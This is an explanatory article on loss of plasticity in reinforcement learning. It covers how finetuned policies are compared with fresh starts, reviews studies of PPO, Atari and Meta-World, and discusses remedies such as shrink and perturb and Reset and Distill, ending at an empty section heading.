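# Loss of plasticity when finetuning neural network policies on new contexts

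## What it means for a policy to lose plasticity

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn from new data. Loss of plasticity is a decline in that ability caused by the network's earlier training. Some of the first careful descriptions concerned image classifiers, but the problem is most serious in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and its training data change whenever its behaviour does. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that such shifting targets are fairly rare in ordinary supervised learning but built into how reinforcement learning agents train.

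When conditions change after a controller has been trained, discarding the old weights seems wasteful, so training continues from them. This often works well, but sometimes the trained network learns the new conditions more slowly than a network with random weights would, or fails to learn them at all.

### Rewards, critics and a single update

A small robot has to find its way out of a maze. At every step it receives an observation (its coordinates and the distances to the nearest walls) and makes a move. In the standard vocabulary, explained in OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, the robot's controller is the agent and the maze is the environment. The policy is the function that maps observations to moves. Here it is a neural network with weights $\theta$ that outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each possible move $a$ in situation $s$.

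After each move the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses $\gamma = 0.99$ in an example. At that value, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ after 15 steps and only 0.84 after 17, so shorter routes give a higher return.

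A reward at the exit gives little hint about which of the forty turns before it were good ones. Most current methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow from each situation. Suppose the critic's estimate at some junction is 0.50. The robot turns left, collects no reward, and arrives at a spot where the estimate is 0.70. The turn went better than the critic had predicted, by

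$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.193.$$

The policy's weights then move a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \delta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{left} \mid \text{junction}).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which changing the weights most quickly raises the probability of turning left at that junction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $\delta$ had been negative, the same formula would have made the left turn less likely. A separate update moves the critic's estimate from 0.50 towards 0.693. (The full algorithm also weights later steps by a power of $\gamma$.) Training repeats these updates an enormous number of times on one set of weights shared across all the robot's mazes, so every maze the robot has practised on influences the final weights.

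On-policy methods learn only from moves the current policy has just made. Off-policy methods can also learn from moves from other sources, such as older versions of the policy or human demonstrations.

### Contexts, and what to do with a new one

Suppose a robot trains on a few hundred maze layouts and is then placed in one it has never seen. The layout is called a context in the literature, meaning a feature of the environment that stays fixed during an attempt but may differ between attempts. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp) lists gravity, the weight of a payload and the placement of walls as examples. Context differs from state mainly in how fast it changes. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot whose joint angles change with every action, while the friction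 of the floor and the load on its back stay the same for a long time.

Environments that differ only in context share the same states and actions. The context $c$ determines how the environment responds to actions, what it rewards and where an attempt begins. Researchers can train a policy on some contexts and test it on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, as its teaching example. In Procgen, researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels of a game and evaluate it on the full range of levels.

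A policy can be run unchanged in a new context, which that survey calls zero-shot policy transfer. This requires no further training and may be enough if the contexts are alike. In some cases it cannot work, however good the first round of training was. If the exit is to the left of a junction in one maze and to the right in another, and the robot's observations at the junction are identical, then a policy without memory must act the same way in both. Beukman and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that has to travel to a goal whose location depends on the context. A single policy that receives no information about the context can do nearly as well as one that does when the goals are close together, but its average performance can be arbitrarily poor when they are far enough apart.

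The other option is to finetune the network, starting from the old weights and training further on the new context. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) defines finetuning in this setting as training with no weights frozen and no penalty for drifting from the old values. If a network finetuned in this way fails to learn, the cause cannot be a deliberate restraint on its weights.

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) compares zero-shot transfer, finetuning and training from scratch on variants of three Atari games. Policies trained on a game's default version often achieved substantial scores on its variants without further training, and finetuning for 10 million steps sometimes raised those scores considerably. Networks trained from random weights for the same 10 million steps also reached a significant level of play on the Freeway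 variants and, to some extent, on Breakout. Some of the apparent transfer therefore came from the 10 million steps of training rather than from the pretrained weights.

### Why old weights ought to help

The case for finetuning depends on dividing the network into two parts. The representation is everything up to the last hidden layer, and it turns a raw observation $s$ into features $\phi(s)$. The head is the final layer, which computes the output as a weighted sum of those features. For a critic, the output is $V(s) = \langle \phi(s), \mathbf{W} \rangle$, where $\mathbf{W}$ are the head's weights. In the maze, the representation might have learned to encode dead ends, corners and openings on the left. A new layout still has these, but in different places. If the features still apply, most of the learning is already done, and finetuning only has to adjust the head's weights.

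The line between a network's representation and its policy is partly a convention. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) cuts game-playing networks at several depths because nobody can say exactly where one stops and the other starts. The share of total training effort spent learning a useful representation ranged from negligible to more than half, depending on the game that received the transferred layers. Finetuning those layers generally worked better than freezing them.

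Recent results mostly support the optimistic expectation that finetuning a trained policy works better than training a new one from scratch. In *H-Zero* (2025), walking policies pretrained on a range of simulated humanoid robots adapted to unfamiliar robots within hundreds of training epochs and outperformed policies that had trained from scratch for thousands. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes environments that differ in one parameter, which governs how an opponent behaves. Across six changes to that parameter, finetuning the old policy beat training from scratch within a budget of 300,000 steps.

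Reusing pretrained weights looks less promising for critics. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from the same pretrained policy each time and varies only the critic. A pretrained critic gave little or no improvement over a randomly initialised one on six tasks, and on several it made learning worse. Old weights therefore don't reliably help or hurt, and their effect has to be measured in each case.

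### The definition

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, found no agreed definition and proposed one that takes in most of its predecessors. In simplified notation, the loss of plasticity on the latest task $T$ is

$$C = c^{(T)}(\theta_{\text{finetuned}}) - c^{(T)}(\theta_{\text{fresh}}).$$

Here $c^{(T)}(\theta)$ is the average loss on task $T$ of a network with weights $\theta$, where "loss" means an error score that training is meant to reduce. Running an optimiser on task $T$ from the already trained network gives the weights $\theta_{\text{finetuned}}$. Running the same optimiser with the same budget from random weights (the fresh start) gives $\theta_{\text{fresh}}$.

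Suppose the score is the share of attempts in which the robot fails to get out of the new maze. After a million steps, the finetuned policy fails in 0.30 of attempts and the fresh start in 0.22. The loss of plasticity is $0.30 - 0.22 = 0.08$. A negative result would mean the earlier training had helped.

The measured loss of plasticity depends on the training budget. If both networks reach a failure rate of 0.15 after ten million steps, the loss of plasticity at that budget is zero, even though the old weights have not changed. A value of $C$ is therefore hard to interpret without its budget. The definition also allows an intervention on the weights before each task, such as re-randomising some of them, so the same formula can measure how well a proposed remedy works. The formula does not include performance on earlier tasks.

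This formula is awkward to apply to policies because it averages over a given distribution of inputs and targets, as in a labelled dataset. A robot's inputs depend on where its own policy takes it, so the two runs do not see the same data. For a policy, the workable version compares the returns of the two runs, with the sign reversed because a higher return is better.

### Broad and narrow senses

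Under this definition, any shortfall counts as loss of plasticity, whatever its cause. Some authors use the term more narrowly. Ahn and colleagues distinguish it from negative transfer, a shortfall that depends on which task came before. A robot trained on mazes with the exit always on the right might struggle to learn mazes with the exit on the left, yet learn anything else well. It would have lost plasticity in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, which requires a general decline in the ability to train.

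Lyle and colleagues use a measure closer to the narrow sense, because it involves no particular next task. They take a network at some point in its training, train it to fit an arbitrary target function on the kind of inputs it is trained on, and record the final error after a fixed number of steps (two thousand in their experiments). Plasticity is a baseline error $b$ minus the average final error over many such targets. With a baseline of 1.0, a trained network that ends at 0.40 has plasticity 0.60, and a new network that ends at 0.25 has 0.75. The change over training is $-0.15$, which does not depend on $b$. Using random targets makes the measure general, but they may look nothing like the next maze.

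*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) also uses a different measure. It considers how far a network is from the lowest loss its architecture could reach, averaged over a distribution of tasks, and how efficiently training closes that distance. By this measure, even a newly initialized network can have a plasticity gap.

Papers also differ over which kind of failure they mean. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a network that can no longer reduce its training error on a new task from one that still can but needs more data. It focuses on a third case, in which training error quickly falls to zero but the network does worse on examples it has not seen. Later papers tend to speak of lost trainability and lost generalisability, though *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual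 Learning* (2025) notes that the terminology is often mixed. The two are related, because a network that cannot fit its training data cannot generalise from it. The loss of generalisation varies widely in size. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), a simple image classifier lost around 10% of its test accuracy over 100 tasks, while a small language model's score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 tasks.

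Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting and overfitting. Forgetting is the loss of old skills. A robot that learns to solve a new maze but can no longer solve the old ones has forgotten, though its plasticity may be intact. Overfitting shows up before any finetuning, as a gap between the policy's return on the mazes it trained on and its return on unseen ones.

### The warm-start finding

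In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) drew attention to the generalisation side of the problem with an experiment on image classification. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, then continued training it on the whole collection. They compared it with a new network trained on the whole collection from the start. Both fitted their training images equally well, but on held-out images, using the Adam optimiser, the new network scored 78.0% and the warm-started one 74.4%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%. Logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, showed almost no such gap.

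The two halves of the data were random samples of the same set of photographs, so the second half added data but no new task. Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes at which warm-started networks caught up with networks trained from scratch, but those runs took about as long, which removed the reason for warm-starting.

Berariu and colleagues reproduced the effect. With Adam, five to ten passes through the first half of the data were enough to produce a gap, before the network had finished fitting that half. The final result got worse when they split the data into more stages or made the stages less alike. Much wider and deeper networks still showed a gap. The gap also remained when they blended gradually from the first dataset into the second, which they note could matter for reinforcement learning, where the data drift slowly as the policy improves. A tenfold higher learning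 rate in the second stage closed much of the gap. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) similarly reports that raising the effective learning rate again after it has decayed can restore much of the feature learning usually seen early in training.

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, ran a fairly direct counterpart to the fixed-label classifier experiments using policies for a simulated maze-navigation task. They pretrained the policies on a fixed dataset for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million gradient steps, and all four scored about the same afterward. They then let each policy continue learning by interacting with the maze, and repeated the whole experiment with 20 random seeds. The longer a policy had pretrained, the less it improved, and those pretrained for one or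 two million steps barely improved at all. Because the starting scores were so close, a difference in initial skill is unlikely to explain this. The experiment shows that extra pretraining made later learning worse, but it included no policy trained from scratch, so it leaves open whether even the most heavily pretrained policy had become a worse starting point than random weights.

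## Comparing the finetuned policy with a fresh start

Slow finetuning may only mean that the new context is hard. For example, a maze full of long dead ends takes any network a long time to learn. Training a new network from scratch on the same maze measures how long, but the experiment by Huang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

### The control experiment

The experimenter first fixes the number of steps each run may take in the new contexts and the number of weight updates per step. Choosing these limits afterwards makes it easy to stop at a point that favours one side. The experimenter then trains two sets of policies on the same contexts with the same architecture and algorithm, one set starting from the pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Each set uses several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the contexts and the random moves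 during exploration. The experimenter keeps some contexts out of training to test both sets at the end.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes the usual measures. Jumpstart is the difference in return before any training on the new contexts. Time to threshold is the number of steps a run needs to reach a chosen return, and asymptotic performance is the return at which it levels off. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the transfer ratio, which divides the asymptotic return with transfer by the one without. The ratio only makes sense for positive returns. If the return is −10 with transfer and −5 without, the ratio is 2, although the policy with transfer is worse. A large jumpstart is weak evidence of plasticity because it measures what the old policy could already do, and a policy that starts far ahead can still fail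 to learn anything more.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to count the earlier training in the comparison. The curriculum survey distinguishes weak transfer, which counts only the training on the new context, from strong transfer, which includes the earlier training too. Weak transfer is the right setting for diagnosing a loss of plasticity, since the aim is to measure how well the existing weights learn from now on. Someone deciding whether to pretrain at all should count the pretraining steps as well.

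The finetuned and fresh runs should differ only in their starting weights, as far as possible. The optimiser Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and normally carries them from one training stage to the next. Ash and Adams reset these averages at every stage when they trained a classifier on photographs that arrived 1,000 at a time, so stale averages cannot explain the gap they found, which grew as more data arrived. The learning rate needs separate tuning for each set of runs, because a rate that suits random weights may be too low for trained ones, as it was in Berariu and colleagues' classifier experiments.

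When actions are continuous, such as the commands to a robot's joints, a pretrained policy and a fresh one can also differ in how much they explore. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used on-policy algorithm, usually draws such actions from a bell curve and adjusts its width $\sigma$ during training. The width tends to shrink, so a pretrained policy may explore very little in a new context, while a fresh start explores widely. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint and continued training for 500 iterations, using 30 seeds. Resetting only $\sigma$, to its initial value of 1.0, let the policy solve the altered task within 100 iterations. Policies without the reset adapted much less well, although a stronger bonus for random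 behaviour also helped. The reset's advantage carried over to a real arm.

A fresh start resets the exploration noise $\sigma$ along with the weights, so a plain comparison would have made a lack of exploration look like a problem with the weights. A third set of runs, which kept the old weights but reset the noise, separates the two effects. Noise also affects the scoring. Grieco and colleagues turned it off for evaluation on a benchmark where a simulated four-legged robot walks on ground of changing friction. A remedy that had outperformed a simple weight penalty in earlier work then scored about 20% lower than the penalty.

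Returns can vary greatly between seeds. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that common practice produces weak statistical evidence. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds affects the chance of missing a real difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) repeatedly drew small sets of runs from a pool of 200 and computed a 95% confidence interval from each by resampling. The intervals were too narrow with 3 runs but good from about 10, which suggests 10 as a rough minimum. However, these intervals combined results from many tasks, and the method is less reliable for a few runs on a single task, which is the usual situation in finetuning.

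The results of finetuning experiments also vary with the pretrained network. Ten runs from one set of pretrained weights show only how those weights behave, so supporting a claim about the pretraining method requires several separately pretrained networks.

### Reading the curves

If the finetuned curve stays above the fresh one, or the fresh one catches up but does not overtake it, earlier training helped and there is no loss of plasticity at that budget. If the finetuned curve rises more slowly but reaches the same level, the network has lost only learning speed, and the measured loss shrinks to zero as the budget grows. In the most severe case, the finetuned curve stays flat while the fresh one rises. If neither curve rises, the algorithm cannot learn the context within the budget from either starting point, so the experiment does not measure plasticity.

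A fast start followed by a low plateau is easy to misread. The finetuned policy improves quickly at first because its old skills already handle part of the new context and need only small adjustments. It levels off when further progress would require learning something new, while the fresh start keeps improving and overtakes it. In the maze, the finetuned robot might keep taking a long detour that it learned early, while the fresh start finds the short route.

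The finetuned policy may also match the fresh policy's return on the training contexts but do worse on unseen ones. This loss of generalisation is the counterpart of Ash and Adams's warm-start gap, and detecting it requires testing on unseen contexts.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has 100 new mazes to learn. The experimenter finetunes ten separately pretrained networks and trains ten others from scratch. The returns here are invented and lie between 0 and 1, and each is followed by the standard deviation across seeds.

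| Steps on the new mazes | Finetuned | Fresh start | Fresh minus finetuned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | −0.27 ± 0.06 |
| 3 million | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.10 |
| 10 million | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| 10 million, tested on unseen mazes | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.07 |

The intervals follow from the spreads. At ten million steps, the standard error of the difference is

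$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06^2 + 0.05^2}{10}} \approx 0.025,$$

and multiplying by 2.1, the appropriate factor for samples of this size, gives 0.05. With only three seeds per set and the same spreads, the interval would widen to about ±0.13, nearly as large as the difference itself.

An experimenter who stops after one million steps will conclude that finetuning is far better than a fresh start. At three million steps, neither is clearly better. At ten million, the loss of plasticity is 0.16 and the transfer ratio is 0.62 / 0.78 ≈ 0.79. Each result is correct for its training budget. If the robot has to be working after a million steps, finetuning is the better choice, even though the comparison at ten million steps shows a loss of plasticity.

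A short training budget can also make finetuning look worse than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes agents that first learned to imitate advice in which one or two skills, such as picking up a key, were faulty. Most began with high returns, but their returns fell almost to zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps of further training, because new updates overwrote the imitated behaviour before the agents had learned to compensate for the faulty skill. They recovered steadily from about 1 million steps onward, so a test that ended there would have made finetuning look like a failure. The experiment included no agents trained from a fresh start, so it is unclear whether the imitation helped in the end.

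### Juliani and Ash's study of PPO

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the control experiment repeatedly on agents trained with PPO. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, which might be expected to protect against plasticity loss. Their main environment was a small grid maze where the agent has 100 moves to collect blue jewels (+1 each) and avoid red ones (−1 each). They also used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite that the agent sees as pixels.

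Training went through ten rounds with 100 environments in each. Between rounds, the environments changed in one of three ways:

- **Shuffled pixels:** the parts of the observation swapped places, in the same way throughout a round but differently from one round to the next.
- **Replacement:** 100 new environments took the place of the old ones.
- **Addition:** 100 new environments joined the old ones, so the training set kept growing.

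One agent kept its weights throughout, and a control agent received new random weights before every round. Juliani and Ash used longer trial runs to choose a round length that gave a new network time to converge. A finetuned network that learned more slowly might still have been improving when a round ended.

The agent that kept its weights did worse than the control with shuffled pixels and with replacement. With addition, it did somewhat better on the training mazes but worse on unseen ones. Shuffling pixels makes the first layer's old weights useless, so some difficulty is understandable. The results for replacement and addition are more surprising, because the new mazes came from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Weights trained on 100 random mazes should be a good starting point for another 100, yet they hindered learning. This suggests that a policy can lose plasticity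 even when the type of task doesn't change.

The maze evidence for this is weaker than the curves suggest, because each condition had only five seeds. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two agents performed alike, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Only the gaps for shuffled pixels were significant, with p-values of 0.04 on the training mazes and 0.02 on unseen ones. The values were 0.47 and 0.40 for replacement, and 0.38 and 0.26 for addition. The case for a loss on mazes of the same kind therefore depends more on CoinRun, where Juliani and Ash report a significant gap under all three changes.

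They also looked for properties of the network that correlated with the loss. Agents with larger weights and more dead units (hidden units that output zero for every input) tended to have lost more return. Gradient size and the size of weight changes between updates had no significant linear relationship with the lost return. In a regression that predicted return on the training mazes from five measurements together, weight size and gradient size were significant but the number of dead units was not, which suggests that dead units had correlated with the loss mostly because networks with large weights also had more of them. On unseen mazes, the number of dead units was the strongest predictor. These regressions had 27 data points for five predictors, and Juliani and Ash note that such correlations cannot establish a cause.

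The study also compared remedies, most of which came from work on supervised or off-policy learning. The results below are for the mazes.

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer reset | Gives the output layers new random weights | Failed under all three changes |
| Plasticity injection | Adds a new trainable output layer and freezes the old one | Worse than plain finetuning under all three |
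| CReLU | Passes on the positive and negative parts of each unit's input separately | Failed with shuffled pixels, worked with replacement and addition |
| ReDo | Re-randomises inactive units | Helped to some extent, but fell below plain finetuning with addition |
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large weights | Helped under all three |
| Shrink and perturb | Scales all weights down and mixes in new random ones between rounds | Helped under all three |
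| Soft shrink and perturb | Does the same in tiny amounts after every update | Helped under all three |
| Regenerative regularisation | Penalises distance from the initial weights | Helped under all three |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the activations within each layer | Restored training return, but was worse than plain finetuning on unseen shuffled mazes |

Combining layer normalisation with soft shrink and perturb, or with regenerative regularisation, fixed both training return and generalisation. Most of the successful methods keep pulling the weights back towards values like their initial ones. In CoinRun, layer normalisation, regenerative regularisation and soft shrink and perturb again did best. Juliani and Ash also tried regenerative regularisation and soft shrink and perturb in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and rare rewards, where the inputs change as the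 agent explores further. Over twenty runs, agents trained with either method earned more reward than the standard agent. All the remedies used settings tuned under the shuffled-pixel condition, so a method that needs different settings elsewhere may look worse than it is.

### What the last-layer result suggests

Giving the last layer new random weights did not restore learning, which suggests that the rigidity was at least partly in the hidden layers. A new last layer has to work with the features that earlier training left behind. The hidden layers were free to change, but training evidently did not rework them well enough. Plasticity injection, which in this study also altered only the output layers, failed as well.

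The clearest evidence for rigid hidden layers comes from shuffling the pixels, the only change that forces the network to relearn its first layer. With shuffled pixels, the last-layer reset did significantly worse than a full reset (p = 0.044 on both training and unseen mazes). With replacement, the two were almost identical on the training mazes (p = 0.99), but plain finetuning was not reliably worse than a full reset there either. A context that changes only the reward, such as swapping the values of red and blue jewels, might leave the old features useful and make a last-layer reset more effective.

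### Cycling through Atari games

In an earlier study, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues used a different design, in which the network revisits earlier tasks. They trained value-based agents, which estimate the return of each possible action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate, on a repeating sequence of Atari games. A network that kept its plasticity should learn a game at least as well on a later visit as on its first. The agents instead lost their ability to learn good policies.

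CReLU, one of the remedies in the table above, came from this work. It appeared to reduce the loss of plasticity when off-policy agents switched between Atari games, but Juliani and Ash found that it failed in PPO with shuffled pixels.

Using first visits as the reference has a drawback, since the network starts only the first game from random weights and has already trained on other games before each later one. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* later used the same design with a single PPO agent that cycled through four simulated bodies and had to make them run, hop or walk.

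Juliani and Ash cite a finding by Abbas and colleagues that the size of weight changes correlated with plasticity loss. Juliani and Ash found no such linear relationship in PPO, so a measurement that tracks plasticity loss under one algorithm may not track it under another.

### Abrupt and gradual change

In these experiments, the task changes abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou tested how much of the plasticity loss comes from changing tasks this way. A small classifier had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, its training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of random guessing within 50 tasks.

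They then divided each switch into steps, first fading the old labels into complete uncertainty and then fading in the new ones. Two steps softened the decline, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a slight loss after task 35. On a text task with learnable rules, they instead gradually increased the share of training examples from the new task. Abrupt switches caused a sharp drop after 12 tasks, while the smallest steps kept performance on unseen text stable.

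Liu and Mou also give a mathematical explanation. Training moves the weights into a basin, a region around a low point of the loss. If the task changes a little, the basin moves a little and the weights stay inside it, so gradient descent can follow the low point to its new position. A large change in the task can leave the weights outside the basin, in a poor region of the new loss. Their theorem shows that gradient descent can follow a long series of small moves, but it assumes that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the previous one, so the low point stays equally low. The theorem doesn't show that a good solution to one task leads gradually to a good solution to any other.

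Liu and Mou's experiments covered only image and text tasks with fixed datasets, and other evidence is less favourable to gradual change. Berariu and colleagues found that the warm-start gap persisted when they gradually blended one dataset into the next. However, they measured generalisation after a single transition, while Liu and Mou followed networks through dozens of tasks.

The evidence in reinforcement learning is indirect. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated walkers whose body mass drifted along a noisy wave, and a navigating agent whose moves failed at a drifting rate. Methods that protect old weights from change outperformed two remedies for lost plasticity, resetting the last layer and re-randomising little-used units. This suggests that keeping old knowledge matters more than regaining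 plasticity when the context changes slowly. But Chua and colleagues did not measure plasticity directly, and a drifting wave returns to similar values, which favours agents that remember them.

Liu and Mou recommend that benchmarks control how abrupt their changes are, because existing ones may exaggerate the loss of plasticity compared with realistic conditions. The right speed of change depends on how the policy will be used. An abrupt test is fair for a delivery robot moved to another building, but not for one whose tyres wear slowly. The four-legged walking benchmark that Grieco and colleagues used picks a new friction value between 0.02 and 2.00 every two million steps, so a collapse there is poor evidence about tyre wear. A better test would keep the same first and last contexts, divide the change between them into 1, 10 or 50 increments, and give every version the same total amount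 of training. The fresh start would do all of its training on the last context.

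## Ruling out other reasons why finetuning stalls

A finetuned policy can do worse than one trained from scratch even if its weights are still easy to train. Its old task may have left it with features or behaviors that make this particular new task harder. It may lose a useful skill before it reaches the situations where it needs that skill. It may explore too little, or learn from a critic whose estimates are wrong. These problems can produce similar learning curves but need different remedies.

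### Negative transfer between robot tasks

Ahn and colleagues found a shortfall that seemed to depend on the previous task. They trained a simulated robot arm on tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks. They used PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. Starting from random weights, both algorithms learned to push an object around a wall (push-wall) and to close a window (window-close) within three million steps. They report success rates close to 1, but elsewhere give a rate of about 0.8 for push-wall.

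They then trained a single network on sweep-into, push-wall and window-close, in that order, for three million steps each. After sweep-into, both algorithms failed completely on push-wall. The same networks then did much better on window-close, though how much better depended on the algorithm.

Ahn and colleagues also measured four properties that earlier studies had linked to loss of plasticity. During push-wall, the networks had many dormant units and a low feature rank, which suggested a loss, but their weights were still changing a lot and the curvature still extended over many directions, which did not. Four remedies, each aimed at one of these properties, left success on push-wall far below that of a fresh start. Two were ReDo and CReLU, which Juliani and Ash also tried. The others were InFeR, which preserves feature rank, and Wasserstein regularisation, which keeps the distribution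 of the weights close to its initial shape.

To see how common the problem was, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 tasks that a new network could learn and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names, such as Push or Window. They trained each network on one task and then another, with at least one of the two from the Plate, Push or Sweep groups. This gave 39 ordered pairs of groups, and running each pair with ten seeds and two algorithms made 780 two-task runs.

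Negative transfer on Meta-World was generally worse with PPO than with SAC, and PPO also did worse on 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. With SAC, Meta-World's Plate tasks rarely caused negative transfer or were affected by it. Push tasks caused little when they came first but were affected when they came second, and Sweep tasks both caused it and were affected by it. The Meta-World figures are averages over tasks drawn at random from each group, so they do not show which individual tasks interfere with each other.

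### Is this a loss of plasticity?

Ahn and colleagues argue that loss of plasticity cannot fully explain these failures. Under the broad definition, the failure on push-wall is itself a loss of plasticity of about 0.8. They are therefore using the narrow definition, and claiming that the network could still learn in general but could not learn push-wall after sweep-into.

Some of their evidence for this is weak. The four properties only correlate with the ability to learn, and the correlations vary between algorithms, so we can conclude little from disagreement among the properties. We can't conclude much from the failed remedies either, because CReLU also failed in Juliani and Ash's mazes with shuffled pixels, where the network had to relearn its first layer.

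The recovery on window-close is better evidence, since a network that had lost all ability to train could not have learned it. But window-close may need less learning than push-wall. The weights had also gone through another three million steps by then, which may have changed their condition. A cleaner test would start several runs from the same sweep-into weights and give each a different second task, using tasks that are equally hard for a new network.

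The variation between pairs is also compatible with a general decline. Suppose training on task A lowers a network's performance by 0.40 on task X and 0.20 on task Y, while training on task B lowers it by 0.20 on X and 0.10 on Y. Task A may just do twice as much damage as B, and X may be twice as sensitive to damage as Y. If A hurt only X and B hurt only Y, a general decline could not explain the results. The group averages for SAC look more like the first pattern. Sweep tasks are both damaging and sensitive to damage, Push tasks are only sensitive, and Plate tasks are neither.

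The most persuasive evidence comes from a smaller experiment with Progress & Compress, an older method that learns each task in one network and stores the result in another. An adaptor passes features from the stored network to the learner. When Ahn and colleagues gave the learner and the adaptor new random weights, SAC still struggled on push-wall. It learned the task only when they also removed the adaptor. The learner's weights were new, so rigid weights cannot easily explain the difficulty. The old features seem to have interfered, at least in this one sequence of tasks.

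A reset removes both rigid weights and unhelpful features, so its success does not show which of them caused the failure.

### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset and Distill, gives up on reusing the old weights for learning. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. Give the policy and critic new random weights and train them on the task.
2. Run the trained policy to collect a set of situations and its action probabilities in each.
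3. Train a second policy network, which never interacts with the environment, to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Store a small sample of the data, so that the second network can rehearse this task when it learns later ones.

For task $\tau$, the second network $\pi_{\text{off}}$ minimises

$$\sum_{s \in D_\tau} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\tau(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \sum_{(s,k) \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

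The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first sum trains the network to copy the new policy $\pi_\tau$ on that policy's data $D_\tau$. The second keeps the network close to each earlier policy $\pi_k$ on the stored samples $M$.

Ahn and colleagues tested the method on sequences of eight tasks. They built the Easy sequence from pairs that had shown no negative transfer and the Hard one mostly from pairs that had. The Random sequence shuffled eight randomly chosen tasks. The table gives the success rate on each task just after training on it, minus the rate from scratch, averaged over the sequence. ClonEx finetunes one network while rehearsing its old behaviour. (With PPO, they used a simpler version of it.)

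| Sequence | Finetuning (SAC / PPO) | ClonEx (SAC / PPO) | Reset and Distill (SAC / PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 / −0.379 | −0.057 / −0.425 | −0.002 / 0.025 |
| Hard | −0.500 / −0.624 | −0.513 / −0.608 | −0.041 / 0.025 |
| Random | −0.193 / −0.425 | −0.276 / −0.438 | −0.014 / 0.013 |

The near-zero results for Reset and Distill are almost guaranteed because it learns every task from scratch. The more informative result is that the second network kept the old skills, with average forgetting of at most 0.05. ClonEx had similarly low forgetting, so its large shortfalls must have come from failing to learn new tasks.

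PPO's shortfall of 0.379 on the Easy sequence is surprising because the pairs in it had seemed harmless. They may have been harmless only for SAC, or damage may have built up over eight tasks, which would be a loss of plasticity in the narrow sense.

The method's main drawback, which Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that earlier training never speeds up later learning. A later version of the study, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), reports that methods designed to increase useful transfer did not solve the problem either.

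### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

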